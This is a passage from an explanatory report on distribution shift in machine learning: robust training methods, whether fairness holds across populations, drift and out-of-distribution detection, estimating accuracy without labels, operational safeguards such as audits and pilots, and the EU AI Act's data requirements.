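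Improvements to ordinary accuracy, by contrast, tend to carry over to shifted data. Across all their tasks and models, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Some of this correlation must arise because some tasks are easier than others under any conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues had found a similar pattern for images. The pattern has exceptions: on the coloured digits, the network with the higher training accuracy did far worse in the test. But where a shift is moderate and does not reverse any important correlation, a developer may gain more from a better ordinary model than from a robust objective.

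The same reasoning applies to features that don't cause the label. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only plausible causes of the label with models that used every recorded feature, on 16 tabular tasks. The models with every feature were more accurate in both familiar and new domains. A symptom, for example, helps to predict a disease even if the strength of the link varies from place to place. Discarding the symptom would protect a model if the link reversed, but that may never happen.

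Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, found that giving every group or class equal representation in training worked about as well as more elaborate robust training methods on the usual worst-group tests. This suggests that the group labels may matter more than the training objective that uses them.

The most basic obstacle is that the training data may lack the information needed to predict well after a shift. Suppose a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 from age, education and occupation. Among people with the same profile, 60% earn that much in one state and 40% in another, because of a difference in living costs that the data do not record. Someone with data only from the first state cannot tell whether the second figure is 40% or 80%. A robust method could make the model less confident, but the data would not show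 whether to raise or lower its predictions for the second state.

#### Which shifts occur in practice?

This obstacle would matter less if most real shifts were covariate shifts, which change only the mix of inputs. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the kind of shift depends on the type of data. People in different places mostly agree on what a photograph shows, so image shifts tend to be covariate shifts. Tables omit many influences on the outcome, so the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), often changes. Jiashuo Liu and other colleagues had reached the same conclusion about tables in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023).

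In the tabular tasks that Gardner and colleagues studied, accuracy fell more when label frequencies changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), and they found no clear relation with their measure of concept shift. These results don't rule out concept shift, because a change in P(Y|X) usually changes the label frequencies as well. Methods designed for label shift also did not close the gaps and often reduced accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, which would be surprising if pure label shift were the main problem.

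### What a few labels can do

In the cases where robust methods clearly help, the developer has extra information. Group DRO needs group labels, and the two successes in the extended WILDS collection used unlabelled data as well as the original labels. Labelled examples from the target population are even more informative, because they are direct evidence about P(Y|X).

Zeng and colleagues measured how many labels a model needs to adapt to a new state. They used three American census datasets and tested 7,650 combinations of dataset, original state and new state, which they did not select for difficulty. They wrote each person's record as a list of short sentences, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They thought the language model's general knowledge might make up for some of the information missing from the tables.

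They compared this approach with 21 others, including boosted trees and five kinds of DRO, and counted how often it was best among the combinations where the winner led by more than one point:

| | No further training | Further training on 32 people from the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

In the insurance data, further training on the 32 extra people improved performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest combinations. The gains were larger where P(Y|X) had changed more. The researchers had used another 32 labelled people from the new state to choose the settings, so the column without further training is not a pure test of transfer. In practice, the comparison is between using all 64 labels to choose settings and using half of them for further training. In two of the three datasets,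 further training was clearly better.

A state agency could often collect labelled data on 32 people, which would serve the same purpose as the lender's few trial loans. A self-driving car company would find it much harder to collect 32 labelled examples of each unusual roadworks layout before its cars encounter one.

### Have large pretrained models removed the problem?

Most of the networks in these comparisons were small by current standards and were trained on far fewer examples than current models. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, attracted attention in 2021 because it lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested several possible reasons, including the captions, the size of the training set and the training objective,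 and concluded that the main one was the diversity of the training images.

On this account, fewer situations are new to large models because they have seen more distributions. They have not learned to handle distributions they never saw. Sketches and night scenes are no longer a shift if the training data contain millions of both. Gaps in the data should therefore still matter. The experiments on web pictures support this, since removing a language filter improved results on foreign landmarks, while adding more data of the same mix barely narrowed the largest model's performance gap between income groups.

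Standard benchmarks may no longer reveal such weaknesses, because the best models answer nearly every question correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

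Part of the fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The best five models solved every family at least once, so their remaining errors do not show that they completely lack the ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

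Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the benchmark only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. The benchmark also doesn't directly test distribution shift, since nobody outside the companies can say which questions resemble the training data. But it does show that a high score on one version of a question does not guarantee the right answer to a slightly different one. For a system that has to recognise pedestrians thousands of times a day, the consistent figure is the more relevant of the two.

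### Choosing a method for a shift

This rough guide is based on the proofs and experiments above and those on importance weighting. "Yes" means that a method can repair the shift if its conditions hold, but a developer often can't check those conditions in advance.

| | Importance weighting | Group DRO | Invariant learning | Feature alignment | Adapting to new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, every kind of input in training | Yes, if the model cannot fit every kind at once | Partly, if the groups capture the change | Rarely needed | Sometimes | Sometimes without labels |
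| Covariate shift, some kinds of input missing | No | No | Only if the same rule holds for the missing kinds | Sometimes | Yes, with labels for the missing kinds |
| Label shift | Yes, if every label occurs in training | Partly, with labels as the groups | No | No, and it can do harm | Yes, by re-estimating label frequencies |
| Subpopulation shift | Yes, if the new mix is known | Yes, with group labels and regularisation | Rarely needed | Sometimes | Yes, with labels from the affected groups |
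| Spurious correlation that fails in use | Only if training has counterexamples | Yes, if the counterexamples form a labelled group | Yes, with enough different environments | Sometimes | Yes, with labels |
| Concept shift | No | No | Only for the part of the relation that stays the same | No | Only with new labels |

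## Does a model that was fair in testing stay fair in use?

After Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of two nationality groups in testing but unequal shares in the pilot. The cause is uncertain, but a change in the population can make a fair model unfair even if the model stays the same. Whether it does depends on how the population changes and on the definition of fairness.

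### Three definitions

Most research compares groups by one of three measures:

- Equal error rates: the miss rate and the false positive rate are the same in every group. Many papers call this "equalized odds".
- Calibration within groups: a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% risk in every group.
- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of every group, whatever the true labels. This is also called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity".

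The conflict between such measures became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

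Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how. In a group with base rate p, miss rate m and false discovery rate d,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × (1 − m).

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to records that also depend on whom the police arrest. If, in each group, 40% of the defendants rated high-risk did not reoffend and 40% of those who reoffended were not rated high-risk, the false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When reoffending rates differ between groups and high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

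Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their version of equal error rates requires true cases to have the same average score, s₁, in every group, and everyone else to have the same average score, s₀. A short calculation shows the conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

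p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁).

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in two groups, the base rates must be the same too, except when prediction is perfect. In that case s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so the fraction on the right is undefined. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

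### Which measure survives which shift?

Suppose a welfare model gives every claimant a risk score of 60% or 10% and flags those with 60%. In testing, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom score 60%. The scores are accurate, so in each group 120 of those 200 people and 80 of the other 800 made an error in their claim. The model meets all three definitions of fairness, which is possible because both groups have a base rate of 20%.

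Group A then stays the same, while group B changes in one of three ways:

- Label shift: only 10% of B's claims now contain errors, but claims with errors look the same as before, and so do claims without errors.
- Covariate shift: 400 people in B now have the higher score, and both scores are still accurate.
- Concept shift: after a change in the rules, only 30% of the people in B with the higher score have made an error. Nothing else changes.

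| | Base rate | Miss rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups in testing | 20% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| B after label shift | 10% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| B after covariate shift | 30% | 20% | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| B after concept shift | 14% | 57% | 16% | 70% | 20% |

Label shift doesn't change the miss rate or false positive rate in group B, just as it didn't for the pedestrian detector on the motorway. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that error rates that were equal in testing therefore stay exactly equal in use, while other fairness measures can change. In the example, most of the people flagged in group B are now innocent, and a score of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 5%.

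Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so a score that gave each person's true risk is still correct. The model's error rates change because more people in B now have the higher score, whether or not they have made an error. Calibration can fail if one score covers people with different risks. For example, the 60% score might combine equal numbers of students with a 50% risk and pensioners with a 70% risk. If the pensioners stop applying, the true rate at that score falls to 50%.

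Under concept shift, both the error rates and calibration can change. The selection rate stays the same if the inputs do, because it doesn't depend on the labels. An office that monitored only selection rates would see no change in the last row of the table, even though 70% of the flags in B are now wrong.

When only the group sizes change, all these measures stay the same within each group. But Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) say in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most real changes combine several kinds of shift.

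### Moving between hospitals

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions using 12,024 American cases. They counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

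To find out what had changed, the researchers tested each part of the data separately. They weighted the cases to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes, and found that three conditions still differed significantly in how common they were. The Colombian patients were also older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40, and the images differed even after accounting for diagnosis, age and sex. No measure of fairness could be expected to hold when all of these change together, but the tests do not show how much each change contributed to the gap.

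Their second study used records from a single Boston hospital. They trained a model on 80% of the 17,641 patients in its general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days. They tested it on a held-back tenth of those patients and on patients from the cardiac units, which had 10,442 in all. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both the general and cardiac units. When the researchers adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates in the general units, the accuracy gap there shrank to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment widened the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and roughly tripled the gap in error rates, from 0.05 to 0.16.

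The original model had served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than patients of other ages in the general units but better in the cardiac units. A correction that favoured them in the general units could therefore have added to their advantage in the cardiac units.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such failures are common. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They studied 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients, such as by age or sex. For each, they checked whether the models with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere.

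Overall performance carried over well in every combination, but fairness often did not. In five of the 16, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. Fairness carried over best for fluid around the lungs, grouped by age, with a correlation of 0.98.

A gap between groups can appear when a model is used in a new place. One model was trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients, so a false positive meant calling a sick person healthy. In California, the false positive rate was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, it was 3.2 percentage points higher for women, because it had risen by about 4 points for women and less than 1 point for men. Some of this could reflect differences in how the two hospitals labelled their images.

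Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model across 42 tests at other sites. Choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographic groups gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. The training method that deliberately removed this information also did best on average. They caution against removing it where a characteristic such as sex affects the risk of a disease.

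Their results also show how definitions of fairness can conflict. Among models that recognised healthy patients, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on how patients were grouped.

### Across states and years

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used American census surveys to predict who earned more than $50,000. Nationwide, the share of people their model predicted would earn this much was 17.7 percentage points higher among white people than among Black people. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced this gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. But when they equalised these shares in one state and used the model in another, the gap could return, and its size was unpredictable.

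Using a model in a later year did much less harm than using it in another state. A national model from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates hardly changed, with or without a correction. The researchers left the reason open, but one possibility is that each group's mix of ages, jobs and education changes slowly over four years but varies widely between states. Rising wages would also make someone with the same age, job and education more likely to earn $50,000. This concept shift would reduce accuracy without changing selection rates, as in the last row of the table above.

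Ding and colleagues also criticise the standard data for testing fairness methods, a 1994 census extract that more than 300 papers on fairness had used. Models trained on it predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, but about 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that in 1994. A simple model was right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of people overall, largely because it could predict a low income for nearly all of them. When the researchers varied the cut-off, the gaps between groups changed substantially, as did the accuracy lost in correcting them. Results from this dataset are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work elsewhere.

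Over longer periods, fairness measures that depend on the labels do drift. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers 1,739,666 operations on American veterans. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict deaths, pneumonia and readmissions after surgery, then checked performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in versions the researchers kept updating to maintain performance for patients as a whole. When the gaps were drifting, updating narrowed them in some cases and widened them in others, so routine retraining is not a reliable way to keep a model fair.

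### Methods and what they need to know

A fairness constraint can sometimes repair biased training data without any information about the target population. Sharma and colleagues cite a proof by Blum and Stangl for a simple model in which the data lack some of a disadvantaged group's favourable cases or label them wrongly. In that model, the most accurate classifier with equal miss rates across groups on the biased data is also the most accurate classifier on unbiased data. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, many methods did badly but three stayed stable, two of which reweight the training examples. But the developer has to know that the data are biased in roughly the way Blum and Stangl assume, since a constraint on the training data did harm in the cardiac units.

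Other methods limit unfairness over a range of possible populations. Like Group DRO, they consider a set Q of distributions, but they constrain the gap between groups instead of minimising the worst loss:

minimise the average loss of f, subject to [max over q in Q of gap_q(f)] ≤ ε.

Here gap_q(f) is the difference between the groups under distribution q, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. The developer has to know how far the target population might differ from the training data, but doesn't need data from that population. If Q is too small, the guarantee may not cover the real change, but a larger Q leaves fewer acceptable models, and those may be less accurate.

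*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses a similar idea to audit finished models. It trained 10,000 classifiers, each on 1,000 records from a credit dataset, and calculated the worst unfairness over all distributions within a small distance of each sample. This figure was usually higher than the true unfairness on the full dataset, so an auditor using it would rarely think a model fairer than it was. However, the samples came from that same dataset, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a move to a new population.

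*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trains a classifier to stay fair whatever the mix of groups, without the developer needing to know the mix in advance. That guarantee alone would not cover the differences in diagnoses and images between the United States and Colombia.

A third approach corrects for a change in the correlation between group and label. Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B were creditworthy in a lender's old data, but the figures are now 45% and 35%. If the groups are the same size, the correlation between group and creditworthiness has fallen from 0.41 to 0.10. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, resample the old data to match the new correlation and then apply an existing fairness method. In this example, they would multiply the share of creditworthy people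 by 0.75 in group A and by 1.75 in group B.

The method needs a sample of labels and group memberships from the target population, but none of the other inputs. It cannot correct for a change in what creditworthy members of B look like in the data. A lender would also struggle to get a representative sample of labels, because it has repayment records only for people it lent to.

If only label frequencies have changed, the lender can use Lipton and colleagues' formula to estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled cases. The lender would have to apply the formula to each group separately, so it would still need to know who belongs to which group.

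Developers can also restrict a model to inputs that meet the conditions for fairness to transfer, but this requires knowing which relationships will change. In the intensive care data, Schrouff and colleagues found that no recorded input qualified, so the model would have had no inputs left.

Keeping a model fair in use often requires some data from the population it will be used on. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, lists 26 approaches, and 13 of them use such data. Nine of the 11 designed only for covariate shift do not use it, but all five designed for label shift, concept shift or a change in group sizes require it.

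#### When nobody records the group

Even a simple check of whether a model is still fair requires data on group membership, which many organisations do not record. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used include patients' race, so they could not measure racial gaps on the images from Maryland, Spain or Vietnam. Sites may also record group membership differently. In the skin study, clinicians recorded the sex of most American patients, while the Colombian patients reported their own.

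The law can also be an obstacle. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and health, with exceptions, and American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on applications for non-mortgage loans. If an organisation does hold this information, setting a different threshold for each group may count as direct discrimination, which Barrainkua and colleagues describe as adverse treatment based on a protected characteristic. Ignoring group membership does not prevent indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

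An organisation may be able to ask a sample of people for their ethnicity or nationality and use the answers only for testing. But people who expect unfair treatment may be the least willing to answer, which would introduce selection bias into the test.

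## Can operators tell when a system has left familiar conditions?

An operator sees a model's inputs immediately but may not learn the correct labels until months later, if ever. A hospital, for example, has X-rays as soon as they are taken, but confirmed diagnoses come later and only for some patients. Most monitoring methods therefore look for changes in the inputs or in the model's outputs.

A change in the whole stream of data calls for a different response than a single odd input does. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that a hospital should re-evaluate its model if the patient population drifts, and retrain it if its performance has worsened. If one scan is odd, the usual assumption is that the model still works but its answer for that scan is unreliable.

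### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. Photographs contain too many pixels for a direct comparison to work well, so developers first reduce each one to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of doing this and found that the model's own output scores worked best overall.

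The company with the pedestrian detector could run such a test on 1,000 of its original test images and 1,000 recent road images, again with one pedestrian in each:

1. Run the detector on both sets and record its confidence, from 0 to 1, that each image contains a pedestrian.
2. For each level of confidence, calculate the share of images that score at or below it.
3. Find the largest gap between the two sets.
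4. Compare that gap with 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of images. If nothing has changed, chance produces a larger gap only about 5% of the time.

| Confidence at or below | Test images | Road images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 6 points |
| 0.6 | 13% | 22% | 9 points |
| 0.8 | 32% | 38% | 6 points |

The largest gap is 9 points and the limit is 6.1, so the company can conclude that conditions have changed. With 100 images in each set, the limit would be 19 points, and a 9-point gap would be too small to support that conclusion. A model with ten outputs needs ten tests, so Rabanser and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the limit for 1,000 images in each set to 7.7 points.

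In their experiments on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, this kind of test detected 47% of simulated shifts when given 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

#### Harmless changes and hidden ones

A test can find a significant shift even when the model is no less accurate. With 100,000 images in each set, the limit in the example falls to 0.6 points, and almost any real difference will exceed it. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

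One suggested way to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones is to label the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then check the model's answers on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. It still requires someone who can supply correct labels quickly.

A failure that affects few cases is hard to detect. If snow appears in 1% of road images and nothing else has changed, the largest possible gap in the test above is 1 point. The company would need about 37,000 images in each set to detect it, and a test with that many images would also flag many harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues, using 1,000 images, detected simulated shifts 84% of the time when the shift affected every image and 54% of the time when it affected one in ten. Testing each group separately helps if the company knows which groups to check, but 20 separate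 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

No test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can detect concept shift. In the previous section's welfare example, the rules changed but the claimants' details and risk scores did not. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), but these need some labelled cases from the new population.

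### Road tests from week to week

When a new version of self-driving software drives more smoothly on public roads than the old one, the software may have improved or the traffic may have been easier that week. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi used a two-sample test to measure the difference in traffic. They trained a network to summarise each recorded traffic scene as 64 numbers, then trained a classifier to guess which of two sets a scene came from. Both sets came from the same version of the driving software.

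For two different weeks in the same region, the classifier picked the correct week 53.3% of the time, only slightly better than chance. For two regions in the same week, it picked the correct region 66.5% of the time. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a minimum size for the shift. Some set of scenes is at least about 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other, while the minimum for the two weeks is about 7 points. Changes between weeks included more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the car.

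The researchers then reweighted scenes from one week to match the mix in two later weeks. The reweighted rates of uncomfortable driving came within 0.96% and 0.50% of the actual rates. These are relative errors, so if the actual rate were 10%, a 0.96% error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

This is a good result for comparing software versions, but it is weak evidence about safety. Discomfort is much more common than crashes, and the company's own formula defines it. The correction also assumes that a given kind of scene is equally likely to cause discomfort in both weeks, which rules out concept shift. The two weeks were also already similar. When each scene was summarized with 128 numbers instead of 64, the method found no particular kinds of scene that had changed, so it had nothing to reweight.

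### Judging one input at a time

A car can't wait for 1,000 images before it reacts to fog, so it has to check each image separately. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is based on the model's confidence in its top answer, with lower confidence suggesting a less familiar input. Another is the error a second network makes when reconstructing the image, since a network usually reconstructs familiar images better.

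Hodge and colleagues reviewed these methods as part of safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe. Developers present their evidence and reasoning in a document called a safety case. It covers a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle should be able to drive. The safety case no longer holds outside that domain, so the car needs a way to detect that it has left.

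An input can be unfamiliar even if it is inside the system's domain. The review gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its domain, and keeping the car in Europe avoids them. But the car may still encounter a rare European sign that the training images hardly cover, or a sign that the images cover but the network failed to learn.

Unfamiliar inputs can also come from faults in the car, such as a blurred camera or a program written for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit. Monitoring is well suited to these faults because they require repair, not retraining.

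Most alarms can be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate, because unfamiliar inputs are rare, as with the pedestrian detector on the motorway. A car that braked for every alarm would itself be dangerous. Hodge and colleagues therefore say that developers must plan in advance how the system will respond to an alarm.

A more basic problem is that models can be confident when they are wrong. If a detector classifies a person in reflective clothing as background with 99% confidence, a score based on confidence will class the image as familiar. Systems can also fail after recognising a hazard, as when Waymo's software detected deep water and kept driving.

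### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator would often rather know a model's current accuracy than whether its inputs have changed. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) instead use labelled data from before deployment to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold.

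In the pedestrian example, the miss rate in the company's test was 6.5%, and the same share of test images scored 0.4 or less. On the road, 12.5% of images score 0.4 or less, so the estimated miss rate there is 12.5%. The true rate is 11%, much closer to this estimate than to the company's 6.5%.

The table shows how far such estimates were from the true accuracy in some of the experiments, in percentage points on average:

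| New data | Average confidence | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, newly collected pictures | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Online comments from WILDS | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Kinds of living things absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Kinds of objects absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold method was better in every row, but its errors were largest for kinds of things that were not in the model's training data, where an operator most needs a warning. An estimate wrong by 18 points could make a failing model look acceptable.

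Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. When the pneumonia detector began to flag 13.5% of patients, for example, it was misdiagnosing 10.5% of patients if an outbreak caused the rise, mostly through false alarms, and 13.4% if a harmless virus caused it. Without further assumptions, operators can know the accuracy only if they can know the new relation between input and label, which requires either labels or a correct guess about the type of shift.

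### Precautions that do not depend on the model

Operators can also limit the harm from failures that no monitor detects. The simplest precaution is to restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to run, for instance to mapped city streets in dry weather. Operators can enforce limits on weather or time of day with a weather service or a clock, even when the model's confidence is high. They lose customers and data outside those limits. A fleet that never drives in fog collects no training data on fog, so the gap will remain when the company wants to expand.

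An operator can restrict a system temporarily by pausing service, as Waymo did with its Bay Area taxis during the November storm. Passengers then lose their transport in bad weather, when they may need it most. The operator also has to pause on some days that turn out to be safe. If two of a year's 20 days of heavy rain bring floods, and the operator can't tell from forecasts which two, avoiding both means pausing on all 20 days, including 18 when the taxis could have run safely.

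Remote assistants can help with situations the software can't interpret, but only if it detects that it needs help. Assistants can also make mistakes. One wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Staffing is expensive because requests come in clusters. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help an hour, about 33 assistants could handle the average load. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and half the cars request help at once, 467 of them will have to wait.

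A staged pilot exposes a small number of people to a new model before everyone else. It delays any benefits and is good at finding only common problems. Amsterdam, for example, stopped its welfare project after a pilot showed that the model flagged too many people. But a failure that affects one case in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not occurring at all in a pilot of 1,000 cases.

If a new release causes the problem, the operator can roll back to the previous version. This is quick if the old version is ready to reinstall, but it removes any improvements in the new one. Rolling back won't fix a fault that both versions share or a problem caused by a change in the world.

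#### Random audits

A pilot produces much better evidence if staff also check random cases, including ones the model did not flag. Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 claims and its model flags 1,000 for investigation. The office also investigates 500 of the other 9,000, chosen at random, and finds errors in 15, or 3%. The model therefore probably missed about 270 errors among the 9,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 160 to 440.

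These labels avoid the selection problem and can reveal concept shift. The office can also use them to retrain the model if it weights each audited claim by 18 to represent the 9,000.

The drawback is that 485 people with correct claims are investigated. The office could reduce this burden by making the audits less intrusive than a full investigation, provided they still find the errors. Error rates for small groups would remain uncertain. If 50 of the audited claimants belong to a minority and two of their claims contain errors, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The office could audit a larger share of that group and use weights to correct for the oversampling, but members of the group would then face more checks.

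A lender's trial loans serve the same purpose, though some of the borrowers will default. A self-driving car company can do the equivalent by having people label randomly chosen recordings as well as those with hard stops. This endangers nobody, but most of the random recordings will be uneventful, so the company pays for many labels to find a few errors.

### What standards and law require

The main guidance on AI and safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe it as a roadmap for managing risks such as poor performance in situations missing from the training data. They consider existing standards too general to apply directly and propose turning them into measurable targets for each dataset. For example, a developer might specify a minimum number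 of different traffic lights, or how much driving to record in each country, at night and in bad weather.

Such targets make gaps easier to find, but a company can meet them with repetitive data, such as ten thousand images of fog from a single morning, which capture little of the variation in fog.

In the European Union, the current text of the AI Act's *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including for the groups of people on whom it will be used. The data must also take into account the place and setting of use. Providers have to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when crime records from earlier patrols determined where police patrolled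 next. *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now take effect on

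- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for welfare and scoring people's credit
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 2 of the Act largely exempts cars, which fall under separate EU law on vehicle approval, so Article 10 does not directly bind robotaxi companies.

The July regulation also makes it easier to test for bias when nobody has recorded group membership. Providers of high-risk systems could already, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards.

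Article 10 gives no number or test for "sufficiently representative". Official technical standards should make the requirement more specific, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the European Parliament reports that the others were still in development.
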